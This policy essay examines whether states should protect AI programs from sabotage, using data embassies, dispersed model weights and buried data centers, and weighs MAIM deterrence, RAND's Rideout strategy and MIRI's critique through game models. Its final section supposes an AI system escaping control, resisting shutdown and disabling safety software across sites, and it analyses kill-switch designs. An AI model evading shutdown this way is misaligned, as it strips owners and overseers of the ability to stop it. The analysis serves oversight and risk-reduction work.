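Estonia, which borders Russia, keeps copies of important government data in Luxembourg. The two countries signed the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* on 20 June 2017. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises where the copies are kept without Estonia's approval, except in an emergency such as a fire. Luxembourg must protect those premises as well as it protects its own. Estonia may encrypt its communications and send data by diplomatic courier. Either country must give 24 months' notice to end the agreement.

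e-Estonia's *Data Embassy*, a government web page, says the site can run the most critical services as well as store backups. It holds ten priority databases, including the population, business and land registers. Estonia announced all this openly. GovInsider reported that the servers' physical location would remain secret, but Digital Watch's *Estonia backed-up national data in its data embassy in Luxemburg* placed them in the municipality of Betzdorf. Losing some of this secrecy matters less than it would for a bunker at home, because Russia would have to attack another NATO country to destroy the servers. A copy in an ally's territory thus raises the cost of an attack as well as lowering its chance of success.

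*Estonia builds cloud government backup in case of Russian invasion* (The New Voice of Ukraine, November 2026), citing Politico, reported that Estonia was preparing to go beyond backing up its data and run its essential services from Luxembourg and other European sites, partly on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. An AI program would likewise need more than copies of its files to keep its services running, but it would also need scarce chips.

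Ukraine had to act much faster. A week before Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, the government still ran entirely on servers in its own buildings, according to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022). Parliament changed the law on 17 February so that government data could leave the country, and Amazon's first storage units reached Ukraine the weekend after the invasion began. Within four months, more than ten petabytes had been transferred, according to Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine’s data to preserve its present and build its future*. That is enough to hold 5,000 copies of a two-terabyte model. PrivatBank, the country's largest private bank, moved 270 applications and four petabytes of data in under 45 days.

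A Ukrainian government data center was among Russia's early missile targets. Microsoft attributes the limited effect of Russia's missile strikes and cyberattacks partly to Ukraine's transfer of government data abroad. Microsoft and Amazon both sell cloud services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but Ukraine's government did keep working. The transfer is poor evidence about deterrence, because it had barely begun when Russia attacked, and Russia was trying to conquer the country rather than destroy its data.

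Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers in 2026 showed that data in the cloud is safe from such strikes only if it has copies in another region. This limits the claim Amazon's Liam Maxwell made to the Los Angeles Times that "you can't take out the cloud with a cruise missile."

### Publishing the weights

A developer can disperse a model most widely by letting anyone download it, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Once people in many countries have downloaded it, no raid on the developer can remove it, and nobody needs a cryptographic test to prove that copies exist. Nobody can recall it either, so an openly released model is the hardest to shut down if it proves dangerous.

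Moonshot also published a technical report and some of the software it used for training. This preserves a little of the company's know-how along with the weights, but does nothing to protect its chips. Every rival also gets the same model and software. Open release suits a state that mainly wants its AI to remain available, but not one that wants to stay ahead, because it gives away the advantage that the copies were meant to protect.

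## Whether an AI program that cannot be sabotaged breaks deterrence

A government with a reserve campus and safe copies of its model weights could tell its rivals that sabotaging its AI program would achieve little. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025, think the world would be safer if no government could truthfully say this. Several RAND researchers argue instead that AI powers would have less reason to fight if neither could cripple the other's program.

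Attacks on data centers have since become a subject of open policy debate. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, described CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by an Obama-era national security adviser that calls for the United States to start preparing drills in response to China's AI development. The report examines how either country could gain or lose power as AI nears artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to match people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

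### How MAIM would work

MAIM starts from the fear that one state's superintelligence would endanger every other state, whether or not its makers kept control of it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that promises would calm this fear. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Rivals would rather stop such a project than wait, and a state that expects to be stopped has little reason to start one.

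Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next. A country only a few months ahead when this began could finish far ahead. They say that in most projections, recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

Rivals would begin with espionage to learn what the project was doing. They could then secretly spoil training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally attack data centers physically. If that failed, they could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the project's owner several chances to back down before a physical attack.

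Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotaging an AI project to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They call the sabotage preemption, but it would be preventive by RAND's definition if the project were still months from superintelligence.

MAIM requires AI programs to remain easy to damage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore call for "formal understandings" that states will not fortify their data centers. They model this on the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defense. They also suggest building data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

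Hendrycks and Khoja think AI programs are vulnerable enough for deterrence to work for now. The largest data centers produce too much heat to bury easily, most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. An owner could fix these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that it would rather spend on getting ahead.

### Why showing resilience would count as defection

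Suppose two rivals can each set the other's AI project back by two years. Neither can expect to reach superintelligence before the other reacts, so both have a reason to negotiate limits. One of them then shuts down its main campuses in front of observers and shows that it could resume work elsewhere within two weeks. Its rival can no longer enforce limits by sabotage, and can only threaten a wider war or accept whatever the protected state does. On this view, the protected state has defected from an arrangement that kept both safe, even if it has not broken any treaty or trained any dangerous model.

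A state could also protect its program in secret, but its rival would then keep relying on a threat of sabotage that no longer worked. The rival would find out only when its sabotage failed, possibly in the middle of a crisis. Disclosure prevents this mistake and leaves more time for diplomacy, but the rival also learns that it has lost its best means of stopping the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI programs "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation". They write that if a state hardens its program anyway, ignores demands for transparency and talks, and carries on after other states have begun to interfere, those states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". They do not describe these steps, but if sabotage can no longer stop the project, the steps would presumably have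 to include something worse than sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that one benefit of MAIM is that the threat of sabotage would make an aggressive state spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. But a frightened state would also spend heavily on protection, and its rivals could mistake its fear for aggression. The condition about refusing transparency and talks is therefore important, because hardening by itself is weak evidence of a bid for dominance.

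An unnamed reader who defended MAIM in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay went further, suggesting that a state could threaten to sabotage any attempt to build a large underground data center. Digging would then be grounds for sabotage, whatever the owner meant to run there. Digging is much easier to see from a satellite than progress in AI, and an unfinished site is easier to damage than a finished one. The same reader called a threat of all-out retaliation against saboteurs "effective hardening", because a program survives if nobody dares to attack it, and considered this a plausible but destabilizing choice.

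Partial protection could be more dangerous than either full protection or none. If a program had excellent computer security and carefully vetted staff but kept its data centers above ground, rivals could not sabotage it covertly and could stop it only with an act of war, such as a missile strike. If the data centers were buried but computer security was poor, rivals could still interfere quietly. A government that wanted protection without provoking a war might therefore do better to bury its data centers before improving its cybersecurity, though it would run a greater risk that someone stole its models.

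In many cases, rivals would also have options besides war and submission. They could steal the weights, buy or smuggle more chips, or catch up a few months later, and burying a data center prevents none of this. They would have to choose between war and submission only if the owner could turn its lead into lasting dominance before they caught up.

### The case for protection

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM clearly lacks four: an obvious red line, a visible attack, certainty about who is responsible, and a shared understanding of the rules. They also doubt the other three: that the ability to retaliate would survive, that retaliation would succeed, and that states could keep control of the technology.

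Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are standards for retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds. Their reply works well for attribution, because sabotage can ruin a training run even if the owner never learns who did it. But it is weak on visibility, because rivals must notice that a recursion has begun to interrupt it in time.

As an alternative, Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could commit to massive retaliation against saboteurs, harden its AI programs, and make it hard for an enemy to judge how advanced the programs are or where to strike. They point out that, under its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States might already answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They call the alternative risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

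They also list as an advantage that it "retains the option of decisive US victory". A Chinese official could quote this phrase as proof that the United States had hardened its program to prepare for a bid for dominance. Because the program would be opaque as well as protected, the United States would have few ways to persuade that official otherwise.

Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), doubted from the start that MAIM's threat would deter anyone. They argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that stops its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose a state values success at 10, stopping at 0, and being sabotaged at -1. Continuing is then the better choice unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 91 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state that could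 not be deterred, because mild interference would slow the state down, show it that others were serious, and steer it toward less dangerous methods.

The RAND researchers also feared that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad intelligence could lead to a mistaken attack, but they blame that risk on the race for superintelligence rather than on MAIM. They are right that the fear would exist without MAIM, but a doctrine under which both militaries prepare attacks on data centers could make it easier to act on.

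Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The number of targets an attacker must hit depends on what it wants to stop. One company's largest training run may depend on a single campus, but American compute is spread over many sites, so an attacker that wanted to stop AI development across the country would have to hit many of them.

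Under Mazarr's proposed "Resilient Equilibrium," the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI progress abroad and keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind. To make itself much harder to hurt, it would hide, disperse, harden and actively defend parts of its AI infrastructure, build in redundancy, and protect hospitals, power grids and other critical systems against attacks that use AI. Mazarr believes the nuclear peace has held because neither side could strike first and get away with it, and he wants to recreate that condition.

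His proposal depends on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge from a thousand small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would let one state dominate the rest. He concedes that "a single, profound threshold" could change this. The plan also has conflicting requirements, since each side is supposed to know what the other is doing while hiding part of its own program. Debs and Monteiro's model of secret military investment suggests that the hidden part could give a rival a reason to attack.

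### What the Rideout strategy would protect

In April 2026, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) developed the case for resilience further in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however the technology develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry inspired the strategy.

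*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique, lists measures for making an AI program hard to sabotage, including hardened and dispersed infrastructure, redundancy, and protection for key people. It also lists two new government bodies, one to monitor foreign AI programs and one to speed up the American response. Protecting people makes sense because an AI program depends on a few engineers who would be hard to replace.

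The strategy could deter an attack only if rivals knew about some of this protection. It would be most useful to reveal that American AI services would keep running after an attack and that American forces could respond quickly to an unfamiliar weapon. The United States could demonstrate both without revealing how capable its best models were. Proving that the protected computers would never be used in a bid for dominance would be harder.

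The critique makes the same point about China, which could interpret hardening as preparation to break out ahead of everyone else or as a sign that the United States expected a confrontation. It also argues that the strategy would probably cost more than its supporters think, since protection takes money and engineers away from research.

Frelinger and Mueller's second measure, countering new weapons, should worry a rival less than hardening does. A state that can defend itself against whatever weapons a more advanced AI invents has less to fear from coming second, so it has less reason to sabotage the leader. The leader also has less to gain from its lead. Supporters of MAIM could accept this measure while still objecting to buried data centers.

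### MIRI's seven conditions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, agrees with Hendrycks and his coauthors that states will act if a rival is building superintelligence. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests their proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds it weak on most of them. The table gives MIRI's conditions and its main doubts. The last column, which is not MIRI's, covers what would change if a state visibly hardened its program.

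| Condition | MIRI's doubt about MAIM | Effect of visible hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line | Progress toward automated research is gradual | A ban on digging would miss a project that stayed above ground |
| The deterring state can monitor the line | Even developers find it hard to predict what a model can do | Construction is easy to see, but its purpose is not |
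| The deterring state can explain the line clearly | The proposal does not define it precisely | A ban on large buried data centers would be easy to explain |
| It can believably carry out the threat | Sabotage would probably cause only delay | The delay gets shorter |
| It would believably be willing to | An open attack risks escalation | Milder methods may no longer work, so more depends on open attack |
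| The threatened harm outweighs the gain | Delay is a small price for world dominance | The price gets smaller |
| The deterred state weighs costs and benefits | Fear or ambition could lead to unusual risks | Little direct change |

Hardening makes it easier to tell when a state has crossed a line, but it also limits what rivals can do in response. A threat against an underground data center would be most believable at the start of construction, before anyone could know what the building was for.

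MIRI classifies sabotage of an AI project as deterrence by denial, because the threat is that the project will fail. It classifies attacks on targets unrelated to AI as punishment. If sabotage only delays a project, MIRI argues, a state that wants to stop a determined rival will have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to get out of control. Hardening the project against sabotage shortens the delay, which gives the state more reason to turn to punishment.

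MIRI has some evidence that sabotage would only slow an AI program down. It says that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. AI chips that differ in location, design and ownership would be harder to destroy with one piece of malware, and staff could cut the power once they noticed the attack. In tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. This slowed both projects, but espionage, cyberattacks and even physical strikes did not stop AI development in any of the games. MIRI acknowledges that this is a limited sample, and players in a game risk much less than governments do.

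MIRI proposes drawing the red line much earlier, for example at making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centers. Outsiders can monitor factories and large buildings, and an attack at that stage would stop dangerous AI long before it existed. But the world would also wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI. Training across many distant sites could also weaken this solution, because each site might be too small to cross the line.

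### A hardening game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a simple game in *Against racing to AGI* to show why some people think states must race. The game is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if neither had. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject it as a description of the AI race, but their payoffs can also represent a decision about hardening. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

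| | B stays vulnerable | B hardens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays vulnerable** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hardens** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B stays vulnerable, A gets 4 by hardening and 3 by holding back. If B hardens, A gets 2 by hardening and nothing by holding back. A therefore hardens in either case, and so does B. Both end up with 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

Now suppose that being the only protected side is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the other side might go to war. Hardening then gives A a payoff of 2 whatever B does. Holding back gives A 3 if B also holds back and 0 if B hardens. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability q, it should do the same when

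3q > 2,

that is, when it is more than 67 percent sure of B. Restraint can now last, but only between states that trust each other or can check.

MAIM's supporters and critics disagree about how the outcomes rank. None of them gives numbers, so the table is an interpretation of their arguments.

| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | MAIM's supporters | Mazarr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only it is protected | 4 | 2 | 4 |
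| Both are vulnerable | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Both are protected | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Only the rival is protected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Likely result | Both harden and are worse off | Both can hold back if they trust each other enough | Both harden and are better off |

In Mazarr's column, mutual protection ranks above mutual vulnerability, which is the only difference from the prisoner's dilemma. Each state still does best by protecting itself, but hardening is no longer a betrayal, because both states prefer being protected to a standoff in which either could attack at any moment.

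### What sole protection is worth

How much a country gains from being the only protected side depends on what a lead in AI lets it do. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. A country with a large lead could then build enough hardware fast enough to make a disarming strike on a rival's nuclear weapons realistic. If this is right, a protected lead could be worth almost any risk.

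*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* gives reasons to doubt that AI would break deterrence. An attacker would have to find every missile submarine at the same time in a vast and noisy ocean. A country can protect its mobile missiles with tunnels, decoys and camouflage, many of them cheap. Decoys also cost less than the interceptors that a missile defense would waste on them. If a rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, an AI lead would bring wealth and influence but not the power to dictate terms.

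The rival's likely reaction matters as much. Suppose a protected lead is worth 4 to a state if the rival accepts it and −6 if the rival goes to war, while mutual vulnerability is worth 3. If the probability of war is w, the lead is worth 4 − 10w on average, which is less than 3 once w is above 10 percent. If an accepted lead is worth 20 instead of 4, w has to be above 65 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja describe superintelligence as a route to total domination, so their account implies that only a very believable threat of war would make a state give it up.

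Fear of domination makes such a threat more believable, because a state that expects to lose everything has more reason to fight. But the same fear that strengthens MAIM also makes it more dangerous to trust a rival, which tempts each side to start digging. If the payoff for being the only vulnerable side is −4 instead of 0, a state has to be 86 percent sure that its rival won't dig before holding back itself, up from 67 percent.

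A danger that both rivals face can encourage restraint. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a set of game models to include risks such as misuse and misalignment (AI not acting as its makers intend) and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) conclude that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If a lead is worth 4, losing control of the AI is worth −20, and the winner of the race has a 10 percent chance of losing control, then winning is worth only 1.6 on average. A government that believed these numbers would prefer mutual vulnerability even if its rival never threatened war.

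Slow construction can also make up for a lack of trust. The simple game assumes that both sides choose once and simultaneously, but a large underground data center might take six to ten years to build. If a rival noticed the digging after a year and started its own site, which took just as long, the first state would be the only protected side for about one year. If the prisoner's dilemma payoffs are treated as yearly amounts, the first state would gain one point in that year and lose one each year after. Even a state that distrusted its rival would therefore do better to hold back if it expected the rival to notice and respond.

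This reasoning fails if a single year of protection is enough to win, so it is stronger if Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive gradually and weaker if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about recursion. It also fails if a state can protect itself without a rival noticing, or much faster than the rival can respond. Dispersing copies of model weights takes days and involves no digging that a rival could see, and a state that already has spare campuses can turn them into a reserve by changing some software.

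### If both sides harden

With two protected AI programs, as with two fleets of missile submarines, neither side could gain much by striking first, so neither would have to act on an ambiguous warning. This argument is the strongest part of the RAND researchers' case, and the history of nuclear forces supports it.

But an AI program that survives an attack keeps improving, while a submarine that survives only keeps its missiles. *Analytical Evaluation Report* objects to the Rideout strategy for this reason, arguing that states might ride out the transition but only postpone their defeat. If both sides harden their programs, neither can interfere with the other's, but the race remains just as important. If one side pulled ahead, the other would have to rely on its nuclear forces, its own progress or a negotiated limit. It could also decide to fight before the gap became too wide, knowing that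 a small raid on data centers would be useless.

Mutual hardening is therefore safest if both sides can still retaliate with nuclear weapons whatever happens in AI, because each can then tolerate being unable to stop the other's AI program. If AI does threaten nuclear forces, protecting the data centers doesn't solve the most dangerous problem, which is that a side could lose its ability to retaliate.

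Other countries would be in a worse position than the two leaders. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a nuclear power with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Two leaders that made themselves safe from each other could make a third country more desperate.

Hardening also removes a possible remedy for accidents. If an AI system escaped its developer's control inside a protected campus, foreign governments could not shut it down. The developer might still be able to, but every extra site and copy it had prepared would make that harder.

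*AI 2040*, a recent plan from AI Futures Project, would respond to this danger by making vulnerability permanent policy. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world deliberately enters "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. The plan relies on openness for much of what MAIM seeks to achieve through threats. States can see what their rivals are doing, so they have less reason to attack on suspicion.

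### Protecting everyday services

Governments have good reasons to protect AI that are unrelated to dominance. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls the continuity of compute "a national security priority", because government, defense and infrastructure systems increasingly depend on AI, and a failure in a data center could spread to all of them. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf show that this concern is realistic. A ban on all protection would require governments to leave hospitals and banks exposed so that rivals could be sure of stopping a training run.

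Protecting the computers that run finished models, while leaving those that train new ones exposed, would still shield much of an intelligence recursion. The recursion would consist largely of running finished models to write the code and design the experiments for the next generation. By the earlier estimate that 25 Nvidia H100 chips can hold a two-terabyte model, a protected hall with 10,000 of these chips could run 400 copies, each working on many tasks at once. The hall would have less than 1 percent of the compute at the largest American site, but it could run the "fleet of thousands of AIs" that Hendrycks gives as an example of a red line. Outsiders could not tell whether the copies were answering patients' questions or designing new models.

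The amount of protected compute is a better guide to whether it breaks deterrence than its declared use, because automated researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a country keeps 5 percent of its training compute in protected halls for essential services. A training run that would take 90 days on all of its compute would take 1,800 days there, or nearly five years. A rival could still stop the country's fastest route to superintelligence by hitting the exposed 95 percent, while hospitals and banks kept working. The ABM Treaty contained a similar compromise, allowing each side 100 interceptors.

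Such a limit would need regular revision. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given model every year, then after three years the same run in the protected halls would take only 225 days. The two sides would have to agree on how fast to tighten the limit, and each would suspect the other of secretly finding a more efficient method.

They would also have to count the protected chips. Hendrycks and Khoja mention devices that verify a chip's location and AI-assisted inspections of data centers, and early research suggests how both could work. Inspectors could check that a hall was no larger than its owner had declared and that its connections to other halls were too slow for training a large model. As with any site visit, they would learn details that could help an attacker.

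Computer security is even harder to divide between legitimate and threatening uses. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that a regime based on sabotage needs security strong enough to keep AI away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to watch and interfere. Government hackers are usually more skilled than terrorists or criminals, so such a level of security may exist at any given time. But it would be hard to maintain, because an owner that fixed a flaw to keep out criminals could unknowingly shut out a foreign agency that relied on it.

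## How revealing resilience could bring on an attack

Two rivals with well-protected AI programs might have no reason to strike first, but each program would be vulnerable until its protection was finished. A government that reveals its plans too early, or only in part, could provoke the attack it hoped to prevent. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that most ways of protecting an AI program give its owner little extra power to attack anyone. Such protection can still alarm a rival that had counted on being able to attack the program later.

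### Striking before the protection is finished

Suppose an attacker values success at 1 and loses 0.5 by striking, whether or not the strike succeeds. While the chance of success is 0.8, a strike leaves the attacker 0.3 better off on average. Once tunnels have cut the chance to 0.1, a strike leaves the attacker 0.4 worse off on average, so the finished tunnels deter an attack.

If nobody were digging, the attacker would have good reason to wait, because it may not know whether the program is dangerous and would gain nothing by destroying a harmless one. If the probability that the program is dangerous is d, striking now gains 0.8d − 0.5. Waiting to find out, and striking only if the program is dangerous, gains 0.3d. Waiting is better whenever d is less than 1, provided a strike will still work by then.

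Announcing the tunnels removes this reason to wait. If the owner will finish them before the truth emerges, waiting gains the attacker nothing, and it should strike now if

0.8d > 0.5,

that is, if it is more than 62.5 percent sure that the program is dangerous. A rival that is 70 percent sure would have waited if it had expected the program to stay exposed, but it attacks when it hears about the tunnels.

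Israel faced a deadline of this kind in 1981. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it had to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor before the Iraqis loaded the first fuel. Bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material, so the fuel would have given Osirak some protection. Some estimates put an Iraqi bomb a year or two away, and others five to ten years. Without the deadline, Israel might have waited for better intelligence. But Prime Minister Begin had another reason to hurry. He feared losing the next election to a party that he thought would not strike in time.

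A closing window does not always lead to an attack. In early 2012, Iran was preparing to move its uranium enrichment into a mountain bunker, and Israel warned that it could not delay a strike much longer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* mentions reports that the Pentagon thought Israel might attack as early as April, but Israel did not bomb Iran's enrichment plants until 2025. Trump threatened Pickaxe Mountain in July 2026, while Iran was still building there, but he said that centrifuges at the site would mean nothing without uranium (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026, *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*). The arrival of uranium may have mattered more to him than the completion of the tunnels.

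For an AI program, the length of the dangerous period depends on the kind of protection. A rival has only days to plan a raid while model weights are being copied to other sites, but years while a data center is being buried. A state that wants both kinds of protection could first set up spare capacity above ground, so that a raid during the digging would achieve less.

### Assuming the worst about what is still hidden

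A government that reveals a secret site to prove that it has reserves also proves that it can keep secrets. Suppose its rival thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the rival's intelligence agencies find nine sites in ten, and a 20 percent chance that they find only half. Agencies that find only half miss 50 percent of sites rather than 10 percent, so they are five times as likely to miss any given site. When the government reveals a site that the agencies missed, the odds that they find only half rise from 1:4 to 5:4, or from 20 to 56 percent. The rival then has to take seriously the possibility that it has missed as many sites as it has found.

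The owner wants the rival to conclude that an attack would fail, but the rival may also decide that the program is larger or more sinister than it had thought, and so value each year of delay more. In the earlier example of a program that takes five years to rebuild, learning of a fifth, hidden site cuts the delay the rival expects from an attack from 4.0 years to 3.2, below its break-even delay of 3.5. If the discovery also makes the rival value each year of delay 15 percent more, the break-even delay falls to about 3.0 years and the attack becomes worthwhile again.

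Even a signal meant to calm a rival can alarm it. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Mueller suggests this happens because foreign audiences can almost always find actions or words that fit what they already suspect.

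An owner could limit such suspicions by giving its rival a maximum as well as a minimum. For example, it could declare its total computing capacity and let inspectors check the figure against chip deliveries. But an attacker would then know how much it would have to destroy.

### Attacking something else

A rival that can't destroy a data center may look for another way to stop the work. Mueller lists chip factories, power stations, transmission lines and the models themselves as possible targets, along with people, from researchers to investors. He warns that protecting only some of these may achieve little, because the attacker can go after the rest.

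Suppose that bombing a campus would gain an attacker 0.3 on average, as before, while attacking the power grid has a 0.6 chance of success and costs 0.4, for an average gain of 0.2. Burying the campus makes bombing it pointless, but the attacker can still gain 0.2 by hitting the grid. The expensive tunnels have cut the attacker's expected gain by only a third, and the owner's citizens now risk losing their electricity.

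RAND's *Space Competition and the Dynamics of Conflict* modeled conflicts over satellites and found a similar pattern, in which better defenses against physical attack led the adversary to change its approach. However, the model was so complex that the researchers had trouble isolating the conditions behind the patterns. In the June 2025 war, Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists as well as bombing the plants, though it might have killed them even if Iran had built everything above ground.

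A rival may also change its method of attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that the result would be "a dangerously unstable situation" if good security left missiles as the only threat to a project. On the other hand, Mueller thinks small covert attacks are especially hard to deter because the attacker expects to escape blame, while the victim would know who had fired a missile. Good computer security would therefore probably mean fewer attacks, but a larger share of them would be open acts of war.

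Before announcing any protection, an owner should find out what an attacker would turn to next. Mueller recommends asking a team to play the attacker, because the most serious weaknesses might not be the most obvious. He also recommends getting better at identifying who is behind covert attacks, which would make them easier to deter without threatening anyone.

### Deeper shelters and better weapons

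Iran has kept digging even though the United States has a bomb that could reach Fordow. Ynet's *'Deeper, larger and more fortified'* (2026) reports that the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain are at least 80 meters deep, that they were untouched in both the 2025 war and the war that began in February 2026, and that even the most powerful bunker-busting bombs might not reach them. In September, Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026) cited a CNN report that the United States was developing ways to strike the site.

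Each advance by either side gives the attacker a new reason to strike soon. An attacker with a new bomb wants to use it before the owner digs deeper, and one that sees new digging wants to strike before the tunnel is ready. Suppose a tunnel takes four years to dig and a bomb that can reach it takes six to develop, and each side begins only when it sees what the other has finished. The program then alternates between six years of safety and four of exposure, so it is exposed 40 percent of the time. If secrecy about the rock and the depth doubled the time needed to develop the bomb, the program would be exposed 25 percent of the time.

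The owner could avoid the gaps by always digging the next tunnel before the new bomb arrives, but this would look to a rival like a program that never stops growing. The owner may do better to emphasize skilled staff and quick repairs, which a more powerful bomb does not make obsolete.

### Testing a bluff

A rival that doubts a claim of resilience can test it with a small attack. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 75 percent chance that a program has a reserve. Using the same values as before, a raid gains 0.3 if there is no reserve and loses 0.4 if there is one. That is an average loss of 0.225, so the rival won't raid on this evidence alone. But if hackers could cut the power to one campus and watch whether the work resumed elsewhere, the rival could raid only if it found no reserve. It would then gain 0.3 a quarter of the time, or 0.075 on average, so the test is worthwhile if running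 it would lose the rival less than that.

Honest owners would face the same test, because a rival can't tell them from bluffers in advance. An owner that passed would prove its resilience, but it might mistake the test for the start of a larger attack and retaliate.

Saddam Hussein's ambiguity about weapons of mass destruction suggests that bluffing can provoke an attack, though he was not claiming that Iraq could survive a raid. The United States invaded in 2003 largely because of weapons that Iraq no longer had. After his capture, Saddam told American interrogators that he had feared showing Iran how weak Iraq was. But he had also denied having the weapons and readmitted inspectors before the invasion, so historians disagree about how far he meant to bluff.

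An owner could give a rival less reason to test its resilience by force if it offered a peaceful test instead. A timed computing test with the main campuses shut down would show the rival how much computing the owner could still do, at less risk to both sides. The owner would have to avoid claiming more than it could demonstrate, since failing its own test would invite a raid.

### When outsiders can no longer stop an AI system

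Unlike a nuclear plant, an advanced AI system might escape its makers' control, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to intervene. Dispersing such a system would make it harder for anyone, including its owner, to stop.

Suppose a system runs at ten sites and can continue from any one of them. If each site has a 99 percent chance of shutting down when ordered, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one keeps running is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. With fifty sites it is 39 percent. A foreign air force with an 80 percent chance of destroying each site would have only an 11 percent chance of destroying all ten. The owner is far more likely than an outsider to stop the system, but dispersal makes stopping it harder for both. The real risk could be much higher if a system resisting shutdown disabled the same safety software at every site.

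A central switch that cuts off all the sites at once would reduce this danger, but it would also give saboteurs a single target. An owner could instead design its chips to stop unless they receive a new authorization every day, but then a raid that destroyed the office sending the authorizations would stop the whole program. A sensible compromise might be five separate offices, any three of which could keep the program running. An attacker would have to disable three offices to stop the work, and any three offices could shut it down by refusing to renew the authorization.

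Foreign observers could watch the owner halt all its sites, perhaps during the same drill that shows it can move work between them. This would be good evidence that the switch works on a cooperative system. It would not show that the owner would notice a loss of control in time, or that the switch would stop a system trying to evade shutdown. The switch also would not reassure a rival that mainly fears the owner will stay in control and use the system to dominate others.

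Even so, a shutdown system that the owner controls is probably a better safeguard than leaving the sites easy to bomb. For bombing to work, a foreign government would have to learn that the AI had escaped control, decide that the owner could not stop it, and attack before it copied itself elsewhere, after which bombing the original campus would achieve nothing.

The greater danger may be confusion about who is responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials advising the president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to establish who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. In such a crisis, a country with a protected and secretive AI program would be an obvious suspect. Its rivals might attack it for something its government had not ordered or was struggling to stop.

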